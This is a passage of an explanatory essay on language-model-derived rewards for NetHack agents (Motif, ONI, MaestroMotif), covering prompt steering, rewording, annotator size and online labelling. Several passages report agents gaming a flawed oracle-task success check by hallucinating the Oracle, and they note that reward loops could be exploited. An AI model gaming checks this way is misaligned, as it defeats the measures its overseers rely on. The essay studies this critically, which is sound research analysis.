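| Monster Slayer | fight, for instance by killing monsters | collect any gold or go down | monsters killed | +150% | 140% to 161% |

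The Monster Slayer killed two and a half times as many monsters as the zero-knowledge agent, and the Gold Collector picked up about twice as much gold. In their blog post, Klissarov and colleagues call it surprisingly easy to steer an agent this way, which seems fair for gold and fighting.

The Descender improved much less, partly because every character starts on level 1, so the measure can't start from zero. If the zero-knowledge agent reached level 3 on average (an invented figure), a 17% improvement would mean level 3.5.

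The episodic count probably limited the Descender too. The message about descending stairs is always the same, so the count capped the reward the agent could get from it, however strongly Llama 2 preferred stairs. Messages about gold and kills come in many wordings, and each wording earns the full reward. A prompt can therefore steer an agent more easily towards things that NetHack describes in many ways.

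The results do not show whether the prohibitions worked. Klissarov and colleagues report only the measure that each prompt was meant to raise, so there is no figure for how much the Gold Collector fought or how much gold the Monster Slayer picked up. Zheng and colleagues later measured both quantities for opposed gold and combat goals, using their own system. The steered agents' lead would probably have been smaller if the baseline had been the default agent, because the default prompt already mentioned gold, monsters and stairs.

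### Which messages rose

Klissarov and colleagues also examined how each sentence changed the reward. Because the raw values of two reward models may be on different scales, they ranked the same held-out messages under each model and listed those that rose the most from their places in the zero-knowledge ranking. The paper's main table labels these messages "most preferred", but a message can rise many places without ending up near the top.

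As expected, the Gold Collector's list includes five messages about picking up between two and seven gold pieces, and "You hear someone counting money." But the first entry is "In what direction?", which Klissarov and colleagues connect with doors, and the list also includes "The door resists!", about a door that won't open. They interpret this as another anticipatory reward, with Llama 2 favoring these messages because there might be gold behind the door.

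That is plausible, but a simpler explanation probably accounts for some of it. The prompt told Llama 2 not to prefer fighting or descending, so messages about those things should have fallen in the ranking, moving everything else up. If 30 messages about combat drop from the top of a list of 100 to the bottom, a door message in 50th place rises to 20th without any change in how Llama 2 rates doors. The same list also includes "It's solid stone." and "You see here a tin.", neither of which has much to do with gold.

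The Descender's list fits the duller explanation even better. The two door messages come first again, although this prompt forbade collecting gold. None of the ten messages mentions stairs, perhaps because stair messages already ranked too high to rise much. The list does include finding a hidden door, which can help an agent get further, but it also includes a tin, a whistle, a gnome corpse and a greeting about the full moon, which depends on the date, not on the agent's actions. Swapping places with the kitten, one of the lowest-valued messages under the default prompt, rose as well. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 took it as a sign of swift movement, but it may have risen simply because it broke none of the prompt's rules.

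The Monster Slayer's list clearly reflects its prompt, since nearly every message is about a fight and the rest are about corpses. The fight messages include hitting a newt, missing a newt, "The jackal bites!" and three more in which a monster attacks the character. Llama 2 seems to have rewarded any sign of combat, whoever was winning.

The message "Really attack the little dog?", which NetHack shows when the character is about to attack a pet, also became more preferred. Messages about attacking pets were among the least preferred under the default prompt, and Klissarov and colleagues attribute the reversal to the new prompt prescribing combat regardless of the target. The prompt listed exceptions for gold and descending, but none for pets. Llama 2 could evidently tell that hurting a pet was bad play, but under the new prompt it was judging fighting rather than good play.

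The reward comes when the question appears, so an agent could collect it and then answer no. The Monster Slayer therefore may not have killed more pets, and Klissarov and colleagues don't report how often it killed them.

### The same request in other words

The hint and steering experiments changed what the researchers were asking for. In the rewording experiment they tried to keep the request the same, including the sentence of hints, and changed the text around it. They call the two prompts semantically very similar, and a casual reader would agree. Side by side, the differences look less trivial:

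| | Default prompt | Reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| name for the two texts | descriptions | messages |
| analysis of each | what it means | its meaning and "obvious effect", using only facts |
| uncertainty | not mentioned | Llama 2 must comment on it |
| place of the hints | before the analysis | after the analysis, just before the verdict |
| basis of the verdict | likely to make progress towards the goal | likely to show improvement with respect to the goal |
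| when to answer "None" | no condition | under high uncertainty |

On the score task, the rewording made no significant difference, with or without the game score as an additional reward. On the oracle task, the agent stayed on the first level and hallucinated the Oracle when the default prompt was used. With the reworded prompt, it learned to go down the dungeon and look for her, even though the flawed success check was still in place.

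According to Klissarov and colleagues, the prompt's wording affects the preferences, the preferences determine the reward, and the reward leads to a behaviour. They report the wording and the behaviour but not the steps between them, so what follows is partly a reconstruction.

Some of the changes could well have altered Llama 2's answers. An annotator limited to obvious effects may rate an event lower if its benefit is only potential. The condition on "None" also matters because the training loss treats that answer as a judgment that two messages are equally good. Under the reworded prompt, "None" could also mean that Llama 2 couldn't determine which was better.

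Not every change in the verdicts reaches the agent, however. Suppose the new wording made Llama 2 less decisive about everything, so that the reward model's values all moved closer together. If each value $r$ becomes $ar+b$, with $a$ positive, the normalised reward is

$$\frac{(ar+b)-(a\mu+b)}{a\sigma}=\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma},$$

which is what it was before. The agent would notice nothing. To affect behaviour, the wording has to move some messages relative to others, for example by making stairs a little more attractive and corpses a little less.

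A small shift of this kind could lead to a completely different strategy on the oracle task because of how the two rewards combine. Until the agent first satisfies the check, it earns nothing from the task, so Motif's reward alone determines where it spends its time. An agent that stays longer on the first level is more likely to find the hallucination trick, while one slightly more inclined to take stairs will get near the real Oracle more often. The task's much larger reward then reinforces whatever the agent had just done.

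In the score task, by contrast, points come from many activities, so an agent that fights a little more and explores a little less may end up with much the same total. Klissarov and colleagues similarly conclude that performance is robust to the prompt when a wider range of behaviour can achieve the task. But they compared only scores, so the two prompts may have produced different styles of play on this task as well.

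A single rewording shows that two prompts with nearly the same meaning can lead to very different behaviour, and that a developer can't safely predict the behaviour by reading the prompt. It can't show how often this happens. The experiment also doesn't identify which phrase was responsible, because the rewording changed so many things at once. It doesn't show how to write safer prompts either, since the reworded prompt wasn't meant to prevent hallucination and may have done so by luck.

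The wording also may not have decided the outcome. The paper doesn't report a control that trains a second reward model on the *default* annotations from a different random starting point. If that change alone had sometimes sent the agent downstairs, it would show that the outcome on this task is fragile in general. The paper also doesn't report the number of training runs in the rewording experiment.

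One gap in the evidence would be easy to fill. Klissarov and colleagues released the annotations from both prompts with their code, so anyone could count how many verdicts the rewording changed and see which messages were preferred more or less often as a result.

Newer annotating models might be less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven language models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and they argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from evaluation methods rather than the models. Motif's method could have a similar effect, because it drops pairs without a recognisable verdict and the two prompts may have lost different pairs. Still, more consistent verdicts would only shrink the initial differences between the annotations. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, who reused Motif's default prompt with the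 newer Llama 3, still describe rewards of this kind as dependent on the prompt.

### Larger and smaller annotators

Klissarov and colleagues also had the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 annotate the pairs, using the default prompt. They trained agents on the level 3 staircase task with a reward derived from each model's annotations plus the task's own reward. The agents' success rate rose with the size of the annotating model. On the oracle task, agents with the 70-billion-parameter model's reward succeeded much more consistently than those with either smaller model's reward.

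The staircase result is more useful than the oracle result. Agents trained with the largest annotator mostly succeeded on the oracle task by making their characters hallucinate, so the oracle comparison may show only that a better annotator produced agents that were better at exploiting the success check. Klissarov and colleagues don't describe how agents trained with smaller annotators played.

The largest model has ten times as many parameters as the smallest, but annotating with it takes only a little over twice as much GPU time. By the estimates on the code page, annotating 100,000 pairs takes about 32 GPU hours with the smallest model, 40 with the middle one and 72 with the largest. The researchers used only the largest model for the zero-knowledge, steering and reworded prompts. A smaller one might have ignored the prohibitions or been more sensitive to the wording.

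They concluded that Motif could benefit from more capable language models in future. A later comparison by Zheng and colleagues gives less reason to expect this. They ran Motif's released code with the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, and trained agents on the score and oracle tasks with five seeds each. They found no significant difference on either task, and used the smaller model from then on.

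The two results are compatible if a better annotator stops helping once the judgments are good enough. Llama 3.1 is newer than Llama 2 and was trained on far more text, so its 8-billion-parameter version may judge NetHack messages better than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 did. The judgments are also not hard early in the game. Zheng and colleagues' simple word-vector reward, which used no language model, came close to Motif on these same tasks. Once an annotator reliably ranks killing a newt above walking into a wall, knowing more about the game may help little. Size could matter again deeper in the dungeon, where the messages are more varied and their meaning depends more on NetHack's peculiar rules.

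The comparison is also less direct because the two papers' tests of model size overlap only on the oracle task. Zheng and colleagues left out the level 3 staircase task, and Klissarov and colleagues report no test on the score task. With five seeds, the tests could easily miss a moderate difference on the oracle task, because a run's success depends on whether the agent happens to discover a particular trick.

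Zheng and colleagues also used a different version of the game, with extra commands that included one for drinking potions. One of NetHack's potions causes hallucination, so an agent could start hallucinating without finding and killing a yellow mold. If that made the false Oracle easier to reach, even a mediocre reward might have been enough, and the difference between annotators would have shrunk for a reason unrelated to how well they judged the messages.

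## October 2024: learning the reward during play

Motif's annotator finishes its work before the new agent starts playing. Zheng and colleagues object that this order assumes part of the problem is already solved. Motif is meant for tasks whose reward comes too rarely to learn from, yet the messages it compares came from agents trained on the game score, which rewards them often. An agent working on the oracle task therefore benefits from a second, much more frequent reward that the task doesn't include. Such a reward may not exist outside NetHack.

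In practice, the agent also can't start learning until the recordings, which take at least a billion steps, and the annotations are complete.

The objection is sound, but for NetHack it matters mostly in principle. Klissarov and colleagues found that games scoring under 700 points were good enough to learn a reward from. But those games came from agents that had pursued the score, so this shows only that the recorded players needn't score well. Recordings of an agent acting at random would be a better test, but *Motif* doesn't report results from any. However, Motif could have used the public recordings of human games. The problem is most serious in an environment that nobody has played yet.

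Zheng and colleagues' alternative, ONI, came out as a preprint in October 2024 and in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* in 2025. While the agent learns to play, a language model labels the game messages the agent has just produced, and the reward changes as the labels arrive. ONI doesn't need recordings or a game score, but it still needs captions for game events. Its standard prompts also contain Motif's hint about killing monsters, collecting gold and going down stairs.

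### Labelling a small fraction of the game

The main engineering problem is that the agent takes steps thousands of times faster than the language model can label messages. On one machine, 480 parallel games produce about 32,000 steps a second. On a separate machine with one modern GPU, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 labels 11 or 12 messages a second, or about 810,000 over the 19 to 20 hours of a two-billion-step training run.

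Zheng and colleagues could have made the agent wait for the labels, but they let every part of the system run at its own pace:

1. The agent plays, and the training program checks whether each message already has a label.
2. If it has none, the program puts the message in a queue.
3. A separate process takes messages from the queue, inserts them into a prompt and sends them to the language model.
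4. The answers go into a table of messages and labels.
5. The training program computes rewards from this table, or from a reward model that it keeps training on the table.

This slows the agent only a little. It takes about 30,000 steps a second with the table alone, and 26,000 when the program also trains a classifier.

The language model labels at most about 0.04% of the agent's observations, or half that on an older GPU. This can be enough because most screens have no message, and each distinct message needs only one label, however often it recurs. For example, once "You kill the newt!" has a label, that label can be reused for two billion steps without another query.

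The queue is last-in, first-out, so the newest message goes to the language model first. If messages arrive faster than answers, the older ones keep waiting and may never get a label. Zheng and colleagues chose this rule because it is simple, and they suggest that a better one might pick the messages about which the reward model is least certain. But the simple rule has the advantage of directing labels to whatever the agent is doing now. ONI is much less exposed than Motif to the failure of Christiano and colleagues' Pong agents, which went wrong because all the human comparisons came from early play.

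One drawback is that the reward changes while the agent is learning from it. The same message may earn nothing at first and the full reward an hour later, which makes the agent's earlier estimates of its future reward wrong. A reward model can also overfit when it has few labels. ONI therefore makes only a few updates to the reward model each time new labels arrive, until it has 25,000 of them. After that, it updates the model continuously. At 11 or 12 labels a second, the first phase lasts a little over half an hour.

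ONI also needs frequent signs of progress, even though it no longer needs a frequent reward. An untrained agent must produce some good messages by accident, which is easy in NetHack because even an unskilled character will soon kill a newt or find a few coins. In a game where random play never led to a helpful message, every label would be "unhelpful" and the agent would have no useful reward to learn from.

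### Three rewards from the same language model

Zheng and colleagues used the system to compare three ways of turning a language model's answers into a reward. They call the simplest one *retrieval*. The language model labels each message $m$ as helpful ($y=1$) or unhelpful ($y=0$), and the reward is the stored label:

$$r_{\text{int}}(m)=\begin{cases} y(m) & \text{if } m \text{ is in the table}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

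*Classification* uses the same labels to train a small network, which reads the message character by character and estimates the probability $p_\phi(m)$ that it is helpful. The reward is 1 if the probability exceeds a threshold $\eta$, normally 0.5:

$$r_{\text{int}}(m)=\mathbb{1}[\,p_\phi(m)>\eta\,].$$

*Ranking* is Motif's method moved online, with the same comparisons and the same Bradley-Terry loss for the reward model $r_\phi$. Only the normalisation differs. ONI has no fixed dataset from which to take a mean and standard deviation, so ranking uses a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the values the agent encounters as it plays:

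$$\tilde r(m)=\frac{r_\phi(m)-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad r_{\text{int}}(m)=\mathbb{1}[\,\tilde r(m)>0\,]\cdot\tilde r(m).$$

An earlier version of the paper by Zheng and colleagues gives the threshold as 1.96 instead of 0. If the values followed a bell curve, a threshold of 1.96 would have rewarded only the top 2.5% of messages, so anyone rebuilding the system should check which version they're using.

All three rewards are then divided by the cube of the episodic count, as in Motif. The table shows how each reward would apply to some typical messages; the values for ranking are invented.

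| Message | Label so far | Retrieval | Classification | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You kill the newt!" | helpful | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| "You kill the gecko!" | none yet | 0 | 1 | 1.1 |
| "$ - 3 gold pieces." | helpful | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| "$ - 300 gold pieces." | helpful | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| "That door is closed." | unhelpful | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Retrieval gives no reward for the gecko because it can't generalise from what it has stored about the newt. Classification can generalise from the spelling. Both methods give three gold pieces the same reward as 300, because only ranking can produce graded rewards.

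Zheng and colleagues reused Motif's default prompt for ranking but wrote a new one for the helpful/unhelpful labels. The new prompt reserved the positive label for "extremely helpful" messages and assigned neutral and lukewarm ones the negative label. Three of its four worked examples were extremely helpful (killing a goblin and reaching experience level 4, hearing someone count money, and picking up five gold pieces), and the fourth, a closed door, was neutral. The ranking prompt had no worked examples. The ranking reward model also seems to have taken both the game state and the message as input, whereas the classifier took only the message. Any of these choices could therefore have caused or hidden a difference in results between ranking and classification.

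### How the three compared with Motif

Zheng and colleagues trained each kind of agent with five random seeds on the score task, the level 3 and level 4 staircase tasks and the oracle task. The policy network again used the CDGPT5 design. They plot the results as curves, on axes that run to about 2,000 points for the score task, 80% success for the two staircase tasks and 40% for the oracle task.

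| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| task's reward alone | reasonable on score, complete failure on the other three |
| classification | matched Motif on everything except the oracle task, where it still did well |
| retrieval | often close to classification, but slightly and consistently worse |
| ranking | no significant gain over classification |

This answers the objection about the dataset, at least for these tasks. An agent can start without recordings or a score, collect its own messages, and do about as well as one trained on half a million comparisons prepared in advance.

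The exception is less worrying than it looks, because the ONI experiments used the original oracle task, not the sober version.

The matches with Motif are more doubtful. With five seeds, noise can easily hide a moderate difference between two agents. Zheng and colleagues also tried more than one weight for each of their rewards and found that retrieval and classification did better on the sparse tasks with larger weights. In the main comparison, they used 0.5 for retrieval and 0.4 for classification on those tasks, while Motif ran with its default weight of 0.1. A larger weight might have helped Motif as well. The rewards that matched Motif were therefore about as good as its standard version, but not necessarily as good as Motif can be.

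The most surprising result is that ranking did not outperform the other methods, since a graded reward should be more informative than a yes or no. Zheng and colleagues suspect that messages vary too little so early in the game for the grading to matter. They give the same explanation for retrieval's good results, since helpful messages like "You find a hidden passage." keep recurring. They expect both ranking and classification to benefit more from a wider variety of messages.

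The count probably also makes degrees of helpfulness matter less. A message earns little after its first appearance, so an agent with a yes-or-no reward already does best by finding many different helpful messages, which in the early game means fighting, exploring and collecting. Ranking the messages would change which of these it does first, but perhaps not enough to change its success rate noticeably.

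In principle, the classifier could also have given graded rewards. Zheng and colleagues tried removing its threshold and using the probability $p_\phi(m)$ itself as the reward, for example 0.6 for a doubtful message and 0.99 for an obvious one. The agents performed about the same, as they did with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.7. The classifier's outputs were close to 0 or 1, which Zheng and colleagues attributed to each message having only one label. If Llama had labelled the same message several times and sometimes given different answers, the classifier could have learned intermediate probabilities.

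### Playing for the intrinsic reward alone

Zheng and colleagues also removed the task's reward and measured the agents' progress by experience level, dungeon level, gold collected and locations explored. Agents with any of the three ONI rewards made meaningful progress on all four measures, and those with the classification reward beat Motif on three. In the earlier version of the paper, agents with the ranking reward reached the highest experience level and those with the classification reward led on the other three measures, so the form of the reward may have affected how the agents played even though it hardly affected their success.

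The agents still made only modest progress, reaching about 40 gold pieces, dungeon level 3 and experience level 4 in the plots. Although the setting is called reward-free, the prompt told Llama to prefer agents that kill monsters, collect gold and go down stairs. Three of the four performance measures follow almost directly from those instructions, so the agents were partly graded on what Llama had been told to prefer. The prompt doesn't mention the fourth measure, the number of locations explored.

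### How few labels were enough

To see how many labels the method needs, Zheng and colleagues first tried labeling more than 0.04% of observations. They gave the language model four older GPUs instead of one, which roughly doubled the number of labels but made no significant difference to performance on the score or oracle task. This suggests that many of the extra labels were redundant.

They then discarded labels at random, keeping 10% or 1%, and trained agents on the oracle task. With 1% of the labels, retrieval collapsed, while classification did about as well as before. One would expect this, because retrieval rewards only messages in the table, and few are left at 1%, whereas a classifier that has seen a few kills can still recognise the others.

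One per cent of 810,000 is about 8,000, so the classifier needed fewer than 10,000 labels. At the three to five seconds that Christiano and colleagues' judges took for each comparison, a person could give that many yes-or-no answers in a day or two. ONI's language model therefore saves a modest amount of human work on this task, which human judges could have done themselves. This conclusion comes from a single task, which has a loophole.

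### Why ranking needed the duplicates

The choice of messages to send to the language model mattered more for ranking than for classification. Zheng and colleagues kept a list of messages from the agent's play and drew random pairs from it for the language model to compare. They tested two versions of the list. The first included each distinct message only once, to save queries, and levelled off at about 70,000 messages. The second included every occurrence, so common messages appeared many times. The agents failed completely with the first list but learned with the second.

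Zheng and colleagues think this happened because the first list gave too little weight to the messages the agent saw most, especially the blank one. Rough arithmetic makes this plausible. ONI annotated a few hundred thousand pairs during a run, so with 70,000 messages, each would have appeared in only about ten pairs. The blank message, which appears on most screens in a game, would have been compared no more often than the description of an obscure item.

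The count prevents an agent from collecting much reward from any one message, so it is less obvious why a bad estimate for the blank message should cause total failure. The normalisation may explain it. If the running mean includes the blank screens, it will lie close to their value. An estimate that is too high then raises the mean, so many good messages fall below the threshold and give no reward. An estimate that is too low lowers the mean, and the agent is rewarded for walking into walls. Zheng and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it would account for a total failure better than a slightly wrong reward for blank screens would.

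Classification did not need duplicates, because the language model judged each message on its own. One query was enough to label a blank message unhelpful. A comparison only ranks a message against one other, so estimating its value reliably takes many comparisons. Comparisons may still give a finer scale, as Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues argue, but ONI shows that this scale is harder to learn when labels are limited and the data keeps changing.

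### A reward made of word vectors

None of these results shows how much the language model contributed. The best check is ELLM-BoW, a simple word-vector reward that Zheng and colleagues used in place of ELLM. "BoW" stands for "bag of words", because the method ignores word order.

If $x_w$ is the ready-made vector for a word $w$ and $e(\text{text})=\sum_w x_w$ is the sum for a whole text, the reward for a message $m$ under a goal $g$ is

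$$r_{\text{int}}(m)=\frac{1}{N(m)^3}\cdot\frac{e(m)\cdot e(g)}{\|e(m)\|\,\|e(g)\|}.$$

On the standard tasks, $g$ was the hint sentence from Motif's default prompt. Zheng and colleagues tried a more sophisticated encoder that reads whole sentences, but it was too slow. Training slowed from 28,000 steps a second to 1,400, even though they stored the results for reuse.

ELLM-BoW kept up with the ONI agents on the four tasks, as it did with Motif. They differed in the test with opposite goals, where Zheng and colleagues used Motif's steering sentences for combat and for gold, without any reward from the game. The two ELLM-BoW agents again behaved almost identically, but with ONI's retrieval reward, one agent concentrated on fighting and the other on gold.

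ELLM-BoW's failure is easy to see with shorter goals. "Collect gold but never kill monsters" and "kill monsters but never collect gold" contain the same words, so their word vectors have the same sum and every message earns the same reward under both goals.

Unlike Motif's steering experiments, this test gives figures for both gold and kills, and with ONI they moved apart.

But the comparison wasn't quite even, because ELLM-BoW received only the goal sentence, whereas ONI's prompts also contained the four worked examples, relabeled to suit each goal. Picking up five gold pieces was labeled unhelpful under the combat goal, as was killing a goblin under the gold goal. Llama still had to generalize from these examples to thousands of other messages, but nobody has shown that it would have followed the word "never" without them.

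A person could also have fixed ELLM-BoW by hand. They could sum the vectors for what the agent should do separately from those for what it should avoid, then subtract the similarity to the second sum from the similarity to the first. The two goals would then get opposite rewards. The test therefore shows that a reward has to handle negation, which is a fairly small part of understanding language.

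The gold-seeking agent may have collected less gold because it obeyed the prohibitions. Judging by the range of the plots, the ELLM-BoW agents collected up to about 15 pieces, and the ONI agents fewer than 10. New levels contain new gold, which an agent that avoids the stairs never reaches.

### What the standard tasks require

Success on the four standard tasks is weak evidence that a reward draws on any deep understanding of NetHack, because a method that only matches words did almost as well. Some judgment about which messages matter does seem necessary, since Klissarov and colleagues' agents made no meaningful progress on the oracle task when every message had the same value. However, Zheng and colleagues did not run this control, and they used a different version of the game with different commands, so even a reward for every new message might have done reasonably well there.

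Much of the judgment may have come from the person who wrote the hint sentence. That person knew that monsters, gold and stairs matter early in NetHack and named them in the goal, so ELLM-BoW only had to find messages that resembled those words. Llama's prompt included the same sentence, so the standard comparison can't separate the effect of Llama's knowledge of the game from the effect of the hint.

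Motif's results with the zero-knowledge prompt are better evidence that the language model contributed something of its own, because that prompt would have given ELLM-BoW only the game's name and a request for progress to match against. Zheng and colleagues always gave ONI either the hint or a more specific goal, so they never compared ONI with ELLM-BoW using a zero-knowledge prompt, where a language model should have had its clearest advantage.

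## December 2024: one reward for each skill, combined by generated code

Motif and ONI both give the agent one reward for the whole game. That works for general aims like fighting or collecting gold, but not for an instruction with steps that must be done in order, such as "find the Gnomish Mines, eat there, then reach the Oracle's level".

The Gnomish Mines are a side branch of the dungeon, entered by a second staircase down on one of levels 2 to 4 of the main branch. The Oracle's level, Delphi, is further down the main branch. To follow the instruction, the agent must go down into the mines, climb back out, and then take the other staircase down. Going upstairs is therefore necessary in the middle of the task but a mistake at the start and end. But Motif's reward model receives only the current message, so it gives the same message the same value at every stage. A reward for completing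 the whole sequence would specify the task correctly, but an untrained agent would never earn it.

*MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) trains five skills, each with its own Motif reward, and has a language model write a program that switches between them. The program can record that the agent has eaten, so no reward has to depend on it. The paper came out as a preprint in December 2024 and at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025.

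### The five skills and their prohibitions

Formally, each skill is an *option*, which has three parts:

$$\omega = (\mathcal{I}_\omega,\ \pi_\omega,\ \beta_\omega).$$

The start rule $\mathcal{I}_\omega(s)$ is 1 if the skill may begin in situation $s$. The policy $\pi_\omega$ chooses actions while the skill runs. The stop rule $\beta_\omega(s)$ is 1 when the skill should end, and the program then picks the next skill.

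The researchers chose the skills themselves and wrote a sentence or two about each for the annotator.

| Skill | What the annotator should prefer | What it should reject |
|---|---|---|
| Discoverer | adventurous play within one level, such as fighting and finding gold or scrolls | changing levels, dropping those items |
| Descender | going down, urgently | staying on the level, going up |
| Ascender | going up a level | staying on the level, "no matter the consequences" |
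| Merchant | negotiating with shopkeepers and selling to them | stealing |
| Worshipper | using altars to identify cursed and blessed items | using them mainly to pray |

All five prompts also told the annotator, "above everything else", to refuse to anger the character's god, for example by making it thunder. This oddly specific rule may have been added to fix something earlier agents did. The agent could pray, and in NetHack praying too often angers the god.

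Because MaestroMotif keeps Motif's threshold, these prohibitions can remove the incentive to do something but can't penalize it. The agent's only reason to avoid angering its god is that an angry god may kill the character, which would end the agent's rewards.

### Building the skills

The work had four phases:

1. Llama 3.1 70B compared pairs of observations separately for each skill, and a reward model for that skill trained on the answers.
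2. The much larger Llama 3.1 405B wrote code for the start and stop rules.
3. The same model wrote a program to schedule the skills during training.
4. One neural network learned all five skills by reinforcement learning.

Only the Merchant and the Worshipper needed start rules. The code for these rules checks for the symbols and colours of shopkeepers and altars around the character, and can also check how many items the character carries. When either rule is satisfied, the running skill must stop. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues note that the rules could also have come from preferences, but that code was possibly simpler and needed less computation.

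The researchers described the training schedule in words: explore each of the first few levels fully, descend to a maximum depth, then return to the top, with interruptions for shops and altars. In one test of the resulting program, the Discoverer explored level 1, the Descender went to level 2, the Discoverer explored that level, and so on down to level 5, where the Ascender took over from the Descender.

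That test was a mock game of 20 turns, which the language model had also written. The model read the record of the game and judged whether it matched the plan. If it didn't, the model looked for the mistake and rewrote the program, up to three times. Because every skill works in the mock game, this test catches errors in the program's logic but not a Descender that can't find the stairs.

The network had the CDGPT5 design plus one extra input, a list of five numbers with a 1 for the active skill and 0 for the others. According to the MaestroMotif code page, it trained for four billion steps. At each step it received only the active skill's reward and no reward from the game.

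### What changed from Motif

| | Motif | MaestroMotif |
|---|---|---|
| annotator | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3.1 70B |
| usable answers | about 90% | about 98% |
| annotator's input | message | message and player statistics, as differences between states 100 steps apart |
| recorded games | reinforcement learning agents | reinforcement learning agents and humans |
| values that earn a reward | top half | top 15% (top 5% for the Discoverer) |
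| episodic count | whole game | last 20 steps |

The statistics were the dungeon level and the experience level. A message alone often doesn't show where the character came from, so it is a poor basis for rewarding an Ascender. A drop in dungeon level from 4 to 3 over the past 100 steps shows that the character has climbed.

The human games came from *Dungeons and Data*. The annotator can only rank events that occur in the recordings, and human players sell items and visit altars, which agents that play for points seldom do. The paper attributes the other recordings to a Motif agent, while the code page attributes them to agents trained on the game score.

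The shorter count removes Motif's limit on the total reward an agent can earn from one message in a game. An agent that triggers the same message at every step soon earns only $1/20^3 = 1/8000$ of the full reward each time. But if it waits until the message has dropped out of the 20-step window, it earns the full reward again, and it could do this about 100 times in 2,100 steps.

The change lets the Descender earn its full reward for each new staircase, which Motif's agent could not do, but slow loops could also earn reward again. The higher thresholds make this less likely because fewer messages earn a reward, and the stop rules can depend on how long a skill has been running. Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues give a different reason for the change. They say a short memory is easier to use in environments where counting over a whole episode is difficult.

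### Turning an instruction into a program

Once the skills are trained, the network stays fixed. For a new task, Llama 3.1 405B reads a description of the task and writes a new program that chooses which skills to use. This takes about 9,000 tokens (pieces of words) on average, which the researchers estimate would cost a few cents and take less than a minute.

The program for the instruction about the mines and the Oracle works roughly like this:

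1. On the level with two staircases down, run the Descender. If the agent arrives on the next level of the main branch, it took the wrong staircase, so run the Ascender and try again.
2. In the mines, run the Discoverer until the agent has eaten.
3. Return to the main branch.
4. Run the Descender until level 9.

The program doesn't need to recognise the Oracle's level. The Oracle is never deeper than level 9, so an agent that gets to level 9 in the main branch must have reached the Oracle's level.

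The first step can go wrong because a character that climbs back up arrives on the staircase it has just used, and the Descender earns its reward fastest by taking that staircase again. This could explain some of the games in which the agent never found the mines, though the paper gives no breakdown of failures.

The printed program also marks the food as eaten when it selects the Discoverer, whether or not the agent has eaten anything. The language model was supposed to correct this in a later step by writing code that reads such facts from the game.

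### How well it worked

Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues tested the system on three kinds of task: reaching places, dealing with shops and altars, and carrying out sequences. They compared it with Motif agents trained separately on each task, which took several GPU-days per task, and with agents trained on the task's own reward plus the game score.

| Task | MaestroMotif | Motif | Task reward and score |
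|---|---|---|---|
| reach the Gnomish Mines | 46% | 9% | 3.2% |
| reach Delphi | 29% | 2% | 0% |
| reach Minetown, a town deeper in the mines | 7.2% | 0% | 0% |
| shop transactions | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| items identified by price | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0 |
| items identified as cursed or not | 1.60 | 0.05 | 0 |

The last three rows are average numbers of items or transactions. They matter in NetHack because a shopkeeper's offer helps identify an unknown item, and a cursed item can be deadly. Agents rewarded for the similarity between their observations and the task description reached the mines in 3% of games and failed at everything else. A language model that chose the actions itself did even worse.

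On the sequences, every alternative the researchers tried failed completely.

| Sequence | MaestroMotif |
|---|---|
| move between the first three levels until the character has 20 gold pieces and 25 kills, then try to quit the game | 24.8% |
| stay on level 1 until experience level 4, then sell an item to a shopkeeper and survive another 300 steps | 7.1% |
| find the mines, eat there after getting hungry, then reach Delphi | 7.9% |

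The figures average nine runs, one for each pairing of three trainings of the skills with three generated programs. Runs that share a trained network are not fully independent, but the gaps are far too large for this to matter.

The 7.9% is low mainly because the skills are unreliable, which better code could do little to fix. If reaching the mines and reaching Delphi were independent, an agent would do both in about 13% of games ($0.46 \times 0.29$), even if it didn't have to eat.

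To test whether MaestroMotif won because its prompts contained more knowledge of the game, the researchers gave the same information, including the skill descriptions and the generated code, to Motif and to the language model that acted directly. Motif reached the mines in 9% of games and Delphi in 1.7%, while the language model reached them in 0.3% and 0%. Motif couldn't use most of this information, because a plan in the annotator's prompt still has to become one fixed reward, which can't represent the order of the steps. The control shows that the knowledge is not enough without a mechanism for acting on it in sequence, but it doesn't show how much the knowledge contributed to MaestroMotif's success.

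### High scores without varied play

Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues also tested agents trained by several methods to maximise the game score, including one that imitated an expert. These agents earned many points but rarely reached the benchmark's target locations or interacted with its shops and altars.

*Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment*, a 2026 post on the conference's blog track, explains that the score is a poor guide because an agent that maximised it perfectly would never finish the game. Monsters keep appearing on every level, so an agent can raise its score indefinitely by staying on the easy levels and killing monsters there.

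This seems to conflict with Motif's results, where agents trained on the score rushed downstairs and died. The agents' strength may explain the difference. A weak agent gets quick points from new levels before something kills it, while an agent that can survive upstairs for a very long time may earn more by staying there. The score gives neither agent much incentive to look for a side branch or visit a shop.

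For the same reason, the comparison is a little unfair to these agents. Identifying an item at an altar earns few or no points, so nobody should expect an agent trained on the score to do it. The result is good evidence that a high score doesn't indicate varied play, but weaker evidence about what the same learning methods could achieve with a different reward.

### Which parts mattered

Training the skills together was essential, because most of them failed to learn to earn their own reward when each trained in separate games. A Merchant that starts alone on level 1 must learn to explore, fight and find a shop before it can practise selling. In joint training, the other skills get it to a shop. The simpler skills improved first and the Merchant and Worshipper followed, although nobody had programmed that order.

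Performance collapsed when the researchers gave each skill its own output layer, a common design, instead of having the skills share one network. They suspect that updates for frequent skills interfered with updates for rare ones, since the Discoverer ran almost 50 times as often as the Worshipper.

Larger Llama models wrote better programs. Checking and rewriting the code improved the results of the 405-billion-parameter model but made no significant difference for smaller ones. Performance fell to about 30% of its full level when the annotator did not receive the player statistics, and by a similar amount when it received the current statistics but not how they had changed. Leaving the human games out of the annotator's input also reduced performance.

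### How much came from people

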